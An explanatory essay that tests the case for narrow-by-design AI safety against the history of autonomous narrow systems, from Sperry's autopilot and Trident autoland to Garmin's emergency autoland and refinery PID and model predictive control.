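# How much real-world autonomy has come from narrow systems, and what that says about narrow-by-design safety

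## Autonomy, generality and the claim to be tested

A robotic lawn mower leaves its dock on a timer, crosses the grass, turns at the edge of the lawn and drives back when its battery runs low. Nobody approves these moves, and the machine does nothing but cut grass. A chatbot is nearly the opposite. It can draft a letter, explain a tax rule or find an error in code, but in its plainest form it only returns text, which has no effect until a person uses it.

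Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Generality is the range of different tasks it can do without anyone rebuilding it for each. The mower has plenty of autonomy but almost no generality, while the chatbot has plenty of generality but almost no autonomy. Competence is how well a system does the tasks it attempts, and it varies separately from both. A mower can miss patches of grass, and a chatbot can get a tax rule wrong.

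The distinction between autonomy and generality matters for the history of automation because machines with hardly any generality have landed airliners, run refineries and driven trains, while open-ended office work and programming took longer to automate. It also matters for safety, because some researchers propose to keep AI safe by keeping it narrow.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre drew the three properties as overlapping circles in *Keep The Future Human*, an essay published in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In the *Executive summary*, he calls them autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The initials spell AGI, which usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", a loosely defined term for human-level AI. Aguirre uses AGI for the region where all three circles meet. He thinks the gravest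 danger lies there, and his policy proposals aim to keep developers out of it.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, gives an example of a system with each property alone: an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre expects them to need "major efforts to manage". A driverless car that drove better than any human would be autonomous and highly capable but not general, because it could only drive.

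Aguirre calls controllable systems outside the central region "tool AI". This class is wider than narrow AI because it includes very general models that only answer questions. Other authors set the boundary differently.

A narrow system is built for a single task or a small family of tasks, whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or it learned them from data. A narrow system that learned its rules is a specialised model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment with nominees from more than 30 countries, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that "can perform a wide variety of tasks". There is no sharp border between narrow and general-purpose AI. Aguirre's table of terms, in Keep The Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, lists the phone assistant Siri as narrow AI and the game-playing program MuZero as general-purpose AI, although Siri arguably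 covers more kinds of task. He warns, however, that the categories are points on continuous spectra.

### Three ways of being narrow

The mower is narrow because it has only wheels and a blade, and no change of instructions will let it answer letters. Software can be limited in the same way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent (a program that takes actions as well as giving answers) whose only tool is a calculator. It could run in the background all day, doing sums without supervision, and so be very autonomous even though it could do almost nothing else.

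Other systems are narrow because of what their developers trained them on. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from data about proteins and has no skill at anything else. Developers can rely on this limit only as far as they know what the training taught. The basic training of language models, for example, consists of one task, predicting the next piece of a text. But text covers almost everything people do, so a model that predicts it well also learns to translate, do arithmetic and program.

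The last way a system can be narrow is by permission, when its operator does not let it do everything it could. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work, might handle this. They compare an AI agent to an employee who is able to do a job alone but still has to ask first. Each agent gets two ratings from one to five, one for what it can do and one for what it may do, and the second cannot exceed the first. Within that limit, the permitted level depends on the risk, who is responsible for mistakes and whether anyone can undo them. For example, a coding agent's change to a stored program is easy to reverse, but a command to a chemical process is not.

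Feng and colleagues make a similar point from the designer's side. They take one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, and keep the model and tools fixed while varying only the user's role. At the lowest of their five levels, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the research but stops to consult the user, and at the fifth, the user only watches.

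These limits vary widely in how hard they are to remove. Widening the mower's range means building another machine, and widening AlphaFold's means more training, but widening a permission may only require changing one setting. Limits made by removing abilities from a general model fall somewhere in between. Zheng and colleagues see the ease of changing permissions as an advantage, because an organisation can raise or lower an agent's freedom as it gains experience. It is also a weakness for anyone relying on narrowness as a safeguard.

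### Domain, fallback and feedback

An operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is approved to act, such as the place, weather, speed and equipment. The car industry calls this an "operational design domain". A robot vacuum cleaner's domain is a dry, level floor with no loose cables. The same machine would not work on a gravel path, even though nothing inside it has changed.

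A human fallback is the person who takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of that domain. When the weight in the bagging area of a supermarket self-checkout doesn't match the item scanned, a lamp comes on and an attendant walks over. One attendant can look after a row of tills because most purchases go through without help. This depends on the machine detecting that something is wrong, which much software does poorly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents with access to email, files and a command line, found that they could carry out such sub-tasks alone but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. A system that gets stuck and waits is less useful than one that hands over in time, but better than one that carries on regardless.

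Feedback control means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting to shrink the difference, over and over. The household thermostat is the usual example. Set to 20 degrees, a simple one switches the heating on when the room falls to 19.5 and off when it reaches 20.5. A finer controller sets the heater's power in proportion to the gap:

power = K × (target temperature − room temperature)

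where K is a constant that the engineer chooses. In cold weather this rule leaves the room slightly too cool, since a gap of zero would mean no heat at all, so engineers commonly add a second term that grows for as long as the gap persists. None of this involves learning, or any model of what a room is. A thermostat can still run a house for years with nobody approving its actions.

### Why autonomy has no single unit

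The best-known scale of autonomy comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts vehicles into six levels. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4, it needs no driver under those conditions, and at Level 5 it needs no driver under any conditions. The scale works reasonably well because the task is always driving, but it doesn't distinguish between narrow and broad conditions within Level 4, which can include both a shuttle that circles one car park and a taxi that covers a whole city.

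Autonomy is even harder to compare across different tasks. In 2003, a working group convened by the US standards institute NIST began looking for a common scale for unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Its central idea was originally "levels of autonomy". By 2007, the group had renamed this "contextual autonomous capability" and split it along three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the surroundings, and the machine's independence from people (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*). A robotic mower on a fenced lawn would be high on independence and low on both kinds of complexity.

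The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further. Its task force on unmanned military systems produced *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), and Board briefing slides list one of the recommendations as "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". It recommended that designers instead specify which functions go to the human and which to the computer. A commentary in the aviation newsletter eVTOL News argues that autonomy has no degrees, because for any given task a machine either acts alone or has supervision. This fits the Board's advice rather well, though it seems to contradict every scale of autonomy. If the answer is yes or no for each task, a whole system's "degree" of autonomy is just a list of the tasks it performs alone, and those tasks vary in size.

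*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) takes a more promising approach and scores autonomy and generality separately. It also scores efficacy, roughly the power to affect the world, and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. All four scales run from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
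| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are old by now, but the pattern is still useful. The car has the highest autonomy of the four and less generality than either language model. The scores within a column are harder to interpret. AlphaGo and Claude both score 3 on autonomy, but it is not obvious what the two scores have in common. AlphaGo gets a 3 because it chooses every move by itself while people start and stop the games, and Claude gets a 3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions on a computer without direct supervision.

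*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on tests of capability. This is a further problem for measurement, because a capable agent has little autonomy if it is set to ask permission at every step.

Autonomy also has a competing meaning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that definition, the thermostat and most twentieth-century automation have almost no autonomy. They have a good deal under the definition used here, which depends on whether a person approves each action.

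With no unit available, plain description does better than a score. Four questions bring out most of what a single number would hide:

1. Which decisions does the machine take unaided?
2. What did people change in the surroundings to make that possible?
3. How many such systems are in use?
4. Who takes over when it fails?

For many robotic mowers, the answer to the second question is a wire that the owner buries around the lawn. The mower then only has to detect a signal, which is much easier than recognising a flower bed, so part of its apparent ability comes from the owner's preparation. The third question separates a working product from a demonstration, which a team of engineers may have supported out of view. Answering the fourth often reveals that a system described as autonomous still involves a person.

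### The argument for staying narrow

Narrow-by-design safety is the strategy of limiting danger from AI by deliberately restricting the range of tasks each system can do. It assumes that narrow systems can supply most of the benefit people want from AI, that their failures stay within bounds, and that developers and buyers will accept the restriction. If all three assumptions hold, people can have most of what AI offers at a risk they know how to manage.

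Aguirre states the first premise for tool AI as a whole: without AGI, "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that physics already has physicists, who need better instruments. He concedes that some cures would come later and calls this "a real cost". The historical record bears directly on the premise because it shows which kinds of work narrow machines took over and which were automated only once general-purpose models arrived. Contests between specialised and general models on the same task are also relevant. The buried wire makes the successes of narrow machines harder to interpret, though. If these machines do well mainly where somebody has adapted the surroundings to them, their benefits will reach only the places where adapting the surroundings is worthwhile.

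The evidence on the second premise comes from accidents, specifically how far the harm spread and whether anyone could have identified that kind of failure beforehand. Harm can be bounded and still severe. A faulty autopilot can kill everyone on board, though it can't empty a bank account. Aguirre contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger, but says only that tool AI is "probably, in principle" manageable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel judge that highly specialised agents are unlikely to affect several sectors at once. That is reasonable, but they give no accident data, and it is less convincing for narrow software that runs in a million identical copies, which could all fail on the same day. For learned systems, experiments on whether a limit survives attempts to remove it provide a second body of evidence.

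The third premise is about behaviour, so the evidence for it is economic: what developers build when they are free to choose, what customers pay for, and whether permissions loosen over time. Aguirre expects companies to turn to smaller and more specialised systems, but only once the law caps the computing power they may use, which requires much less of companies than voluntary restraint. Zheng and colleagues expect most real-world applications of AI agents to stay at the lowest three of their five permission levels, where people start, approve or supervise the work. That would show a large buyer accepting a limit on autonomy but not on generality, because an agent held to those levels can still run on a general-purpose model.

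## Autopilots and automatic landing, 1912 to 2026

The Sperry company developed the first gyroscopic autopilot for aircraft in 1912. A gyroscope is a fast-spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing the same way when the frame around it tilts, so the angle between the wheel and the aircraft shows how far the aircraft has tipped or turned. Just as a thermostat uses feedback to correct temperature, Sperry's device used it to correct this angle, moving the control surfaces to keep the aircraft level and on its heading.

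Lawrence Sperry demonstrated the autopilot in France on 18 June 1914. He flew past a grandstand with his hands in the air while his assistant, Emil Cachin, climbed out along one wing. Cachin's weight tipped the aircraft, and the autopilot levelled it. On the last pass Sperry climbed out on the other wing, leaving the pilot's seat empty.

The autopilot could hold a course but not choose one, yet this was enough to replace some human work. In 1931 the American pilot Wiley Post flew around the world with a navigator, Harold Gatty, in 8 days and 16 hours. Two years later Post did it alone in 7 days and 19 hours, using a Sperry autopilot and a radio direction finder.

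Early autopilots tended to overcorrect, and steering towards a line shows why. Suppose an aircraft is a distance y to one side of its intended path. Banking towards the path accelerates the aircraft sideways. If the autopilot banks only in proportion to y, the aircraft gains sideways speed all the way to the path, crosses it and swings back from the other side like a pendulum. The usual remedy appears in simplified form in Osder (1967), in *Avionics Requirements for All Weather Landing of Advanced SST's*, a study of supersonic airliners that a Sperry division prepared for NASA:

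commanded bank = K × (y + a × rate of change of y + b × running total of y)

K, a and b are constants. As the aircraft approaches the path, the second term opposes the first, so the wings level out before the aircraft reaches it. The third term removes any steady offset, as a similar term does in more precise thermostats.

### An automatic landing, step by step

A landing needs a reference outside the aircraft. The standard one is the Instrument Landing System (ILS), which the international aviation body ICAO adopted in 1948. A transmitter beyond the far end of the runway, called the localizer, sends out two overlapping radio patterns, one to each side of the centreline. The aircraft's receiver compares their strengths, which are equal when the aircraft is on the centreline. A second transmitter, beside the runway, uses the same method vertically to mark a descending path called the glide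 slope.

With figures that Osder gives as typical of 1960s jets, the landing goes like this:

1. About nine nautical miles out, the aircraft turns onto the localizer and flies level along it for about two minutes, slowing down as it goes.
2. It meets the glide slope, tips into a descent and follows the beam down at about 120 knots.
3. Near the ground the glide slope becomes too distorted to follow, so the autopilot drops it and holds the rate of descent it already has.
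4. At about 50 feet, a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, triggers the flare. The nose comes up, the throttles close, and the descent slows from about 10 feet per second to about 1.
5. If the aircraft has been pointing partly into a crosswind, it swings its nose into line with the runway just before the wheels touch.
6. The localizer, which is still usable on the ground, guides the aircraft along the runway as it slows.

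The third step needs care, because suddenly losing the beam could jolt the aircraft. Saul and Wilson (1963), in *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft*, described how the Douglas DC-9 handled this. As the aircraft passed over a radio marker before the runway, the autopilot began steering by a stored vertical speed and gradually reduced the beam's influence to zero.

The flare is also feedback control. For example, an autopilot could set its target descent rate, in feet per second, to 1 + 0.18 × height in feet. The target would then be 10 feet per second at a height of 50 feet and 1 at the runway, and the autopilot would only have to keep raising or lowering the nose to match it.

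These steps require little of the machine except accuracy, provided other conditions stay within limits. Osder lists what engineers would have to specify to optimise such a system: the speed at each point, the shape of the beam, the order in which flaps and wheels come down, the aircraft's balance, the wind, the angle at which it joins the approach, and how sharply it may manoeuvre. Performance can collapse quickly if the joining angle is wrong. Six nautical miles out, the edge of a typical localizer beam was only about 2,000 feet from its centre, while an airliner at 160 knots, banking at 30 degrees, has a turning radius of 3,000 feet or more. An airliner that met the beam there at a right angle would overshoot however good its autopilot was, so somebody had to bring it in at a gentler angle or from further away.

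### Cables, beams and the pilot in the loop

During the Second World War, bombers returning to Britain in the early morning sometimes found all their airfields in fog. The government formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 and 1946 to work on the problem. Taylor (1945) explained in *Automatic Blind Landing* that the instrument landing system (ILS) would soon make bad-weather approaches much easier, so the unit's next major step was to automate the landing itself.

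The ILS of the time was accurate enough only down to about 200 feet, where the pilot had to see the runway or abandon the landing. To guide aircraft the rest of the way, BLEU's engineers laid cables about a mile long on either side of the runway. A detector in the aircraft picked up their magnetic signal, and a new radio altimeter measured height to within two feet. McManus's *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* summarized the early findings as showing that an extended version of a standard autopilot could land an aircraft equipped with a radio altimeter and an automatic throttle.

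The cables did the same job as the wire around a robotic mower's lawn, and like the wire, they worked only where someone had installed them. In April 1956 BLEU lost the use of Woodbridge, the only airfield with a suitable installation, which interrupted its work on landing jets. The engineers resumed elsewhere and adjusted the system flight by flight. In a logbook for a Canberra jet bomber, one technologist noted a "pronounced float" in a tailwind in March 1958 and "hands and feet off" by August. By October 1958 BLEU had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. In *Blind Landing*, its superintendent, Charnley, described a system that used ILS for the approach and cables and an altimeter for the last part, and argued that it landed more precisely than human pilots.

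Most airports had no room for mile-long cables. In the early 1960s, new ILS aerials made the localizer accurate enough to replace the cables. This made automatic landing practical at many more airports, though each still had to install and maintain the better transmitters.

American engineers were more doubtful about leaving the touchdown to a machine. Mentour Pilot's *Blind faith the development of automatic landing part two* recounts that in 1961 the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) was developing its own method, which kept the pilot in the loop. That year it also sent a Douglas DC-7 to Britain for BLEU to equip and test. After more trials in Atlantic City, the agency strongly supported fully automatic landing from then on.

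Not all manufacturers followed at once. The DC-9 design that Saul and Wilson presented at an FAA symposium in 1963 had a single autopilot, and they counted the pilot, the copilot and the autopilot as three separate ways of controlling the aircraft. The autopilot flew only down to 100 feet, where the pilot landed if he saw the runway and climbed away if he didn't. In 1967 Osder still described rival British and American philosophies, and he criticised a mode favoured in America that let pilots feed corrections into a working autopilot. He argued that an autopilot needed no corrections if it was flying properly, and that if it wasn't, the corrections would probably have to pass through the parts most likely to have failed.

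### The first passengers and the first fog

On 10 June 1965 a Trident jet of British European Airways (BEA) landed at Heathrow from Paris with 80 passengers. According to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a column in the journal Aircraft Engineering, it was an "Autoflare" landing, in which the autopilot controlled the descent and the flare while a pilot steered left and right. London Air Travel's *BA100* (2019) therefore overstates it by calling it the first fully automatic landing of a commercial passenger aircraft.

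According to a detailed chronology in a pilots' forum thread, *The first autoland in commercial service?*, Pan American made the first landing in passenger service with all three axes under automatic control, in New York on 27 February 1967. The Trident followed that May. The first such landing in real fog was on 9 January 1969, when a French Caravelle landed at Paris Orly in visibility of about 200 metres. The Caravelle had 56 people on board, according to TravelUpdate's *Which airline made the world's first autoland in passenger service?*

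Accounts also differ on when a Trident first landed in dense fog. Some give 4 November 1964, on an airline flight with 40 metres of visibility. TravelUpdate's *Does anyone remember the Hawker Siddeley Trident?* and MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* both give 4 November 1966. The later date is much more likely, because the regulator did not approve even Autoflare for passenger flights until 3 June 1965. The 1966 landing was probably a trial without paying passengers, since BEA's Tridents were not approved to land in visibility as low as 200 metres until 1972.

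By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. The VC10, another British airliner, made only 3,500 before its operator cut back use of the system in 1974 for economic reasons. The Trident's home airport was Heathrow, where fog could stop flying for days, and its operator, BEA, had far more to gain from automatic landing.

### One accident in ten million

British regulators wanted an automatic landing system to cause no more than one accident in ten million landings. No single autopilot of the period was reliable enough for that, so the Trident had three channels with no parts in common. Each calculated the control movements separately. If one channel's output differed from that of the other two, switches disconnected it and the landing continued. Engineers call a system "fail-operational" if it keeps working after a part fails. Brown and Gurney's *Manual landings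 in Category 3 conditions* says that international opinion had long considered such a system necessary for landing in visibility below 400 metres.

An invented example shows what voting achieves. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 landings, independently of the others, and that an accident follows if at least two fail in the same landing. With p = 1/10,000, the chance is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

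or about 3 in 100 million. The target allows 10 in 100 million, so the three-channel system meets it, while one channel alone would miss it by a factor of a thousand. There is a price in maintenance, because with three channels at least one will fail in about every 3,300 landings. Osder complained that designers kept buying safety in this way at the expense of reliability, and that monitoring circuits could become more complex than the devices they monitored.

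The calculation depends heavily on the channels failing independently. A shared fault that disabled all three channels once in a million landings would by itself exceed the target tenfold. A distorted radio beam is a shared fault, because all three channels would follow it and the voting would not detect the error. A design that makes no such comparison is even more vulnerable. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a single faulty sensor could trigger an automatic nose-down command.

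Counting safe landings could not have settled the matter. If the true accident rate is p, the chance of n landings without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time, and this works out at about 3/n. Even if all 50,000 Trident landings were free of accidents, they would support only

3 / 50,000 = 6 in 100,000

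which is 600 times the target. BLEU's first 2,000 landings would support a bound of 1.5 in 1,000. Reaching one in ten million by counting would take about 30 million landings without an accident, or some 9,000 years at the Trident fleet's average pace between 1965 and 1980.

Engineers therefore had to use the system's known structure to argue that it met the target. They can measure how often a gyroscope or an amplifier fails, draw a "fault tree" of the combinations of failures that would cause an accident, and add up the probabilities. Test landings provide more evidence than a count of accidents, because each one also yields a touchdown point and a rate of descent. Engineers can compare the spread of these measurements with the length of the runway and the strength of the wheels, though they still have to make assumptions about rare extremes that no test has produced.

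Engineers can draw up a fault tree for automatic landing because the task is closely specified. There is one correct path to the runway, a few quantities describe the aircraft's position relative to it, and engineers can set a limit for each quantity in advance. Nobody could draw up a similar fault tree for "handle my correspondence", because there is no agreed list of the ways a letter can go wrong. This supports narrow-by-design safety, but not for every narrow system. AlphaFold is also narrow, but its skill is spread over many learned values, which engineers cannot test one by one as they can test amplifiers.

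### Garmin's emergency system

Airline autoland relies on a crew to fly the aircraft to the approach and monitor the landing. Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, built a system for small aircraft whose pilot may be unconscious. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. The system then picks an airport, plans a route around terrain and weather with the fuel available, communicates with air traffic control, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine (Ryan 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

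Garmin Autoland was first certified in May 2020, for a single-engine Piper. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had the system (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*), and that year's additions included its first twin-engine jets. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted one recorded activation in a real emergency.

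On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying an otherwise empty Beechcraft King Air out of Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft was built in 1984 and had been fitted with Garmin's Emergency Autoland system ten months before the flight. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the cabin suddenly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks and the system took control. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew a wide circle to line up with the runway, and landed safely.

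On the way, it repeatedly broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, although neither pilot was. The operator said that the pilots had left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had gone, and that they watched it and were ready to take over. The operator has an interest in defending its crew's judgement, but another pilot gave its account some independent support. He told AIN that he had heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The FAA, by then the Federal Aviation Administration, said that it was investigating, and Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, reported that the National Transportation Safety Board was deciding whether to investigate too.

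The operator also complained, mildly, that the system was "all-or-nothing". The pilots could switch it off, as King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* notes, but they could not take over only some of its tasks. The false broadcast is a small example of the drawbacks of narrow design. The system's fixed message did not cover two conscious pilots who preferred to let it fly, so controllers had to plan for an emergency that was partly fictitious.

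One successful landing is very weak statistical evidence of reliability, because even a system that worked only 5% of the time could succeed on its first attempt. Confidence in Garmin's system has to come from its certification flights and engineering analysis, much as it did for the Trident.

### Why airliners still carry pilots

An airliner that can land itself still needs someone to prepare it. *Landing a plane without training might just be possible. Here's how* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Boeing 737's autoland takes dozens of steps to set up. One instructor has reduced this to 20 steps for a non-pilot in an emergency, who would still have to set the speed, heading and altitude and lower the flaps and wheels.

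Wind also limits when autoland can be used. On a Boeing 747-400, the maximum is a headwind of 25 knots, a tailwind of 10 knots and a crosswind of 25 knots, or a crosswind of 5 knots with one engine out. Autoland works best in fog with steady air and worst in strong gusts, when pilots can usually see the runway and land by hand.

Emergencies that no one has specified are another obstacle to removing pilots. In 1967 Osder reported universal agreement that avionics could not match a pilot's judgement in abnormal circumstances. Garmin's system has narrowed that gap by choosing an airport and a route, but Sweeney and Ali note that it does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel or has jammed controls. Even rare emergencies matter at airline standards. If an emergency that only a pilot could resolve arose once in 100,000 flights, and was otherwise fatal, removing the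 pilots would add accidents at 100 times the rate that regulators allowed for automatic landing. A system used only in emergencies is much easier to justify, because the alternative is an aircraft that nobody is flying.

The first of the four questions to ask about any autonomous system is what it decides unaided. Airline autoland decides how to move the controls and throttles, while people decide where to land and whether to attempt it. Once turned on, Garmin's system makes those decisions too.

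Automatic landing systems have relied on people for more than guidance beams. Aircraft on the ground can bend the localizer signal by reflecting it, so in fog controllers must keep a protected area clear until each arrival has left the runway, which reduces the number of flights a busy airport can handle. *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969), a report of an address by BLEU's superintendent, O. B. St. John, warned that the larger airliners about to enter service might make such interference worse. Garmin's system doesn't need a crew to set up the approach, but in Colorado controllers still helped by clearing it to use any runway and closing the airport to other traffic.

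Airlines have routinely used automatic landing for more than half a century, whereas Garmin's system is widely installed but has hardly ever been used. The fallback on an airliner is the crew, who can disconnect the autopilot or order an automatic climb away from the runway. With Garmin's system, the pilots can take back control if they are conscious, but there is no fallback if they are not.

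## Factories, trains and mines, 1959 to 2026

Oil refineries depended on automatic control before they had computers. In 1951 an American company designed a refinery for a site in Asia. The officials in charge asked the designers to take out most of the automatic controls so that thousands of people could have jobs reading gauges and turning valves, and they were willing to accept worse products in return. *Taking a Look Back at Control*, Pitt's history for chemical engineers, reports that the designers studied the idea and replied that it was impossible, because such plants could no longer run without automatic control.

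Each of those controllers held one quantity, such as a temperature or a flow, near a target a person had chosen. Computers made it possible to automate that choice too.

### The computer at Port Arthur

In March 1959 Texaco connected a digital computer to a unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, and let it adjust the process by itself. The computer was an RW-300 from Ramo-Wooldridge, a company that worked on ballistic missiles and wanted civilian customers. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) describes it as the first industrial control system based on a digital computer. It took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Five moved the valves that fed the reactor, and the other nine only changed the targets of ordinary analogue controllers. Early control computers mostly worked through such controllers, so a plant could keep running when its computer was off.

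Pitt reports that the computer raised the share of propylene converted to gasoline from 80% to 91%, which is about 14% more gasoline from the same feed. The computer cost $98,000 and paid for itself in less than three years.

Accounts of the installation differ on the date and the chemical process. Pitt dates it to 12 March, while McMahon, in *Remembering Simon Ramo, PhD, forefather of modern industrial process control*, gives 15 March and describes the process as isomerisation, which rearranges the atoms within a molecule. The date remains uncertain, but the process was almost certainly polymerisation, which joins small molecules into larger ones. Bennett, Pitt and the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* all describe it as polymerisation, and making gasoline from propylene requires larger molecules.

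In November 1962 a computer at Imperial Chemical Industries' soda ash plant in Fleetwood, Lancashire, operated 98 control loops with no analogue controllers in between. Engineers had limited trust in such machines, so many early plants kept analogue controllers for their most important loops. These took over automatically if the computer failed to send a new value in time. Bennett notes that instrument makers strongly promoted this arrangement, partly because it protected their sales of analogue equipment.

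### Paper mills that went back to manual

Some plants installed a computer and then used it less and less. In *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?*, Richardson recalls working as a control engineer at International Paper, which had put IBM 1800 computers into many of its mills. The 1800 supervised analogue controllers, and he was "a bit spooked" to see their knobs turn by themselves. The computer's optimising programs worked, but he often found operators running the process by hand, and eventually the 1800 did little more than collect data.

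Richardson doesn't explain why the operators did this, but his account of the next generation of computers suggests one reason for caution. These minicomputers were designed for offices and laboratories, and in a paper mill, vibration shook their circuit boards loose and chemicals in the air corroded their connectors. When the minicomputer at the mill in Panama City, Florida, stopped, the mill had to add an operator while an engineer drove four hours from Alabama with a carload of spare parts.

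International Paper switched to rugged computers built to military specifications and installed them in pairs, so that either could take over from the other within a quarter of a second. It also built control rooms with airlock doors to keep out the chemicals. In 1981 the company started up a new mill in Mansfield, Louisiana, with no manual back-up, so the mill shut down if the computers failed. A paper mill can manage without a human fallback because stopping it is safe, though expensive, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Operators who rarely run a plant by hand also get out of practice, which makes them a weaker fallback than they seem.

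### PID, the standard controller

Most of the loops beneath these computers used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and they still do. *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026), a review of a century of control engineering and robotics, puts PID controllers in the "overwhelming majority" of basic loops in the process industries. The formula is

output = P × e + I × (running total of e) + D × (rate of change of e)

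where e is the error, meaning the target minus the measurement, and P, I and D are constants that an engineer chooses. The autopilot formula for steering towards a runway has the same three parts.

Suppose a steam valve heats a tank that should be at 80 degrees, with P = 5, I = 0.5 and D = 3. The tank is at 77 degrees, so the error is 3. It is warming by 1 degree a minute, so the error is changing by −1 a minute, and the running total so far is 36. The controller sets the valve to

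5 × 3 + 0.5 × 36 + 3 × (−1) = 30% open

If the tank later settles at 80 degrees with a running total of 40, the first and last terms are zero and the valve stays 0.5 × 40 = 20% open. That lets in enough steam to replace the heat the tank loses, though the controller has no information about the tank's size or insulation. In a 2011 review of control in the process industries, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues attribute PID's success partly to the fact that engineers can generally set it up without a model of the process and tune it fairly easily.

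The running total causes trouble when a valve reaches its limit. If the tank starts very cold, the valve opens fully, but the total keeps growing. By the time the tank reaches 80 degrees, the total is so large that it holds the valve open and the temperature overshoots. Engineers call this "windup", and a common remedy is to hold back the total while the valve is at its limit. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compared several controllers and found that PID with this protection performed well, though a predictive controller that accounted for the limits did better. It still favoured PID for most engineering uses because it is simpler to install and adjust.

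### Model predictive control

A PID loop adjusts one valve based on one measurement. In a refinery, though, opening one valve can change a dozen temperatures and pressures, and the most profitable settings usually lie at the edge of several limits. In the early 1960s companies tried to solve this with the mathematics that guided missiles. They had little success, because engineers could write accurate equations for a missile but not for a chemical plant, where catalysts age and every unit is different.

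Industry's own answer was model predictive control (MPC), which Shell engineers first applied in 1973. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe the cycle, which in a refinery repeats about once a minute:

1. Measure the current state of the plant.
2. Use a model of the process to forecast how the plant would respond to different sequences of moves over a set period, called the horizon.
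3. Find the sequence that keeps the forecast closest to the targets without breaking any limit. Most versions minimise the sum of the squared errors, often with a penalty for large or sudden moves.
4. Carry out only the first move, then start again with new measurements.

The heated tank can serve as an example. Suppose the valve cannot open beyond 40%, and the model is

temperature in one minute = temperature now + 0.1 × (valve opening in % − 20)

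When the tank is at 77 degrees, the best plan is to open the valve to 40% for one minute, 30% for the next and 20% after that, which gives forecasts of 79, 80 and 80 degrees. The controller sets the valve to 40% and discards the rest of the plan. A minute later the tank is at only 78.6 degrees, because some cold liquid has flowed in. The new plan starts with 34%, which should bring the tank to 80. Replanning every minute lets the controller correct for events the model left out.

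Most of the models come from experiments on the plant itself. Engineers move each input 8 to 15 times and record what happens. The test runs day and night and can take two weeks. Qin and Badgwell warn that such models generally cannot predict accurately beyond the range of the test data. In effect, that range helps define the controller's operating domain.

MPC usually sits on top of PID loops instead of replacing them. In a typical refinery, one program chooses settings for the whole plant each day, another refines them for each unit every hour, MPC changes the targets of the PID loops every minute, and the loops move the valves every second. The profit from MPC comes mainly from running closer to the plant's limits. If a reactor must stay below 200 degrees and its temperature swings by 5 degrees either way, operators can aim no higher than 195. If better control reduces the swing to 1 degree,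 they can aim for 199. Craig and colleagues quote one large vendor's typical gains as 3–5% more output and 3–5% less fuel. Refineries process so much oil on such thin margins that even these modest gains are worth having.

Qin and Badgwell asked vendors in mid-1999 how many MPC applications they had installed. The total was over 4,600, more than twice the figure from five years earlier. All but 93 used linear models, and these divided up as follows:

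| Industry | Linear MPC applications, 1999 |
|---|---|
| Refining | 1,985 |
| Petrochemicals | 550 |
| Chemicals | 144 |
| Pulp and paper | 68 |
| Food processing | 51 |
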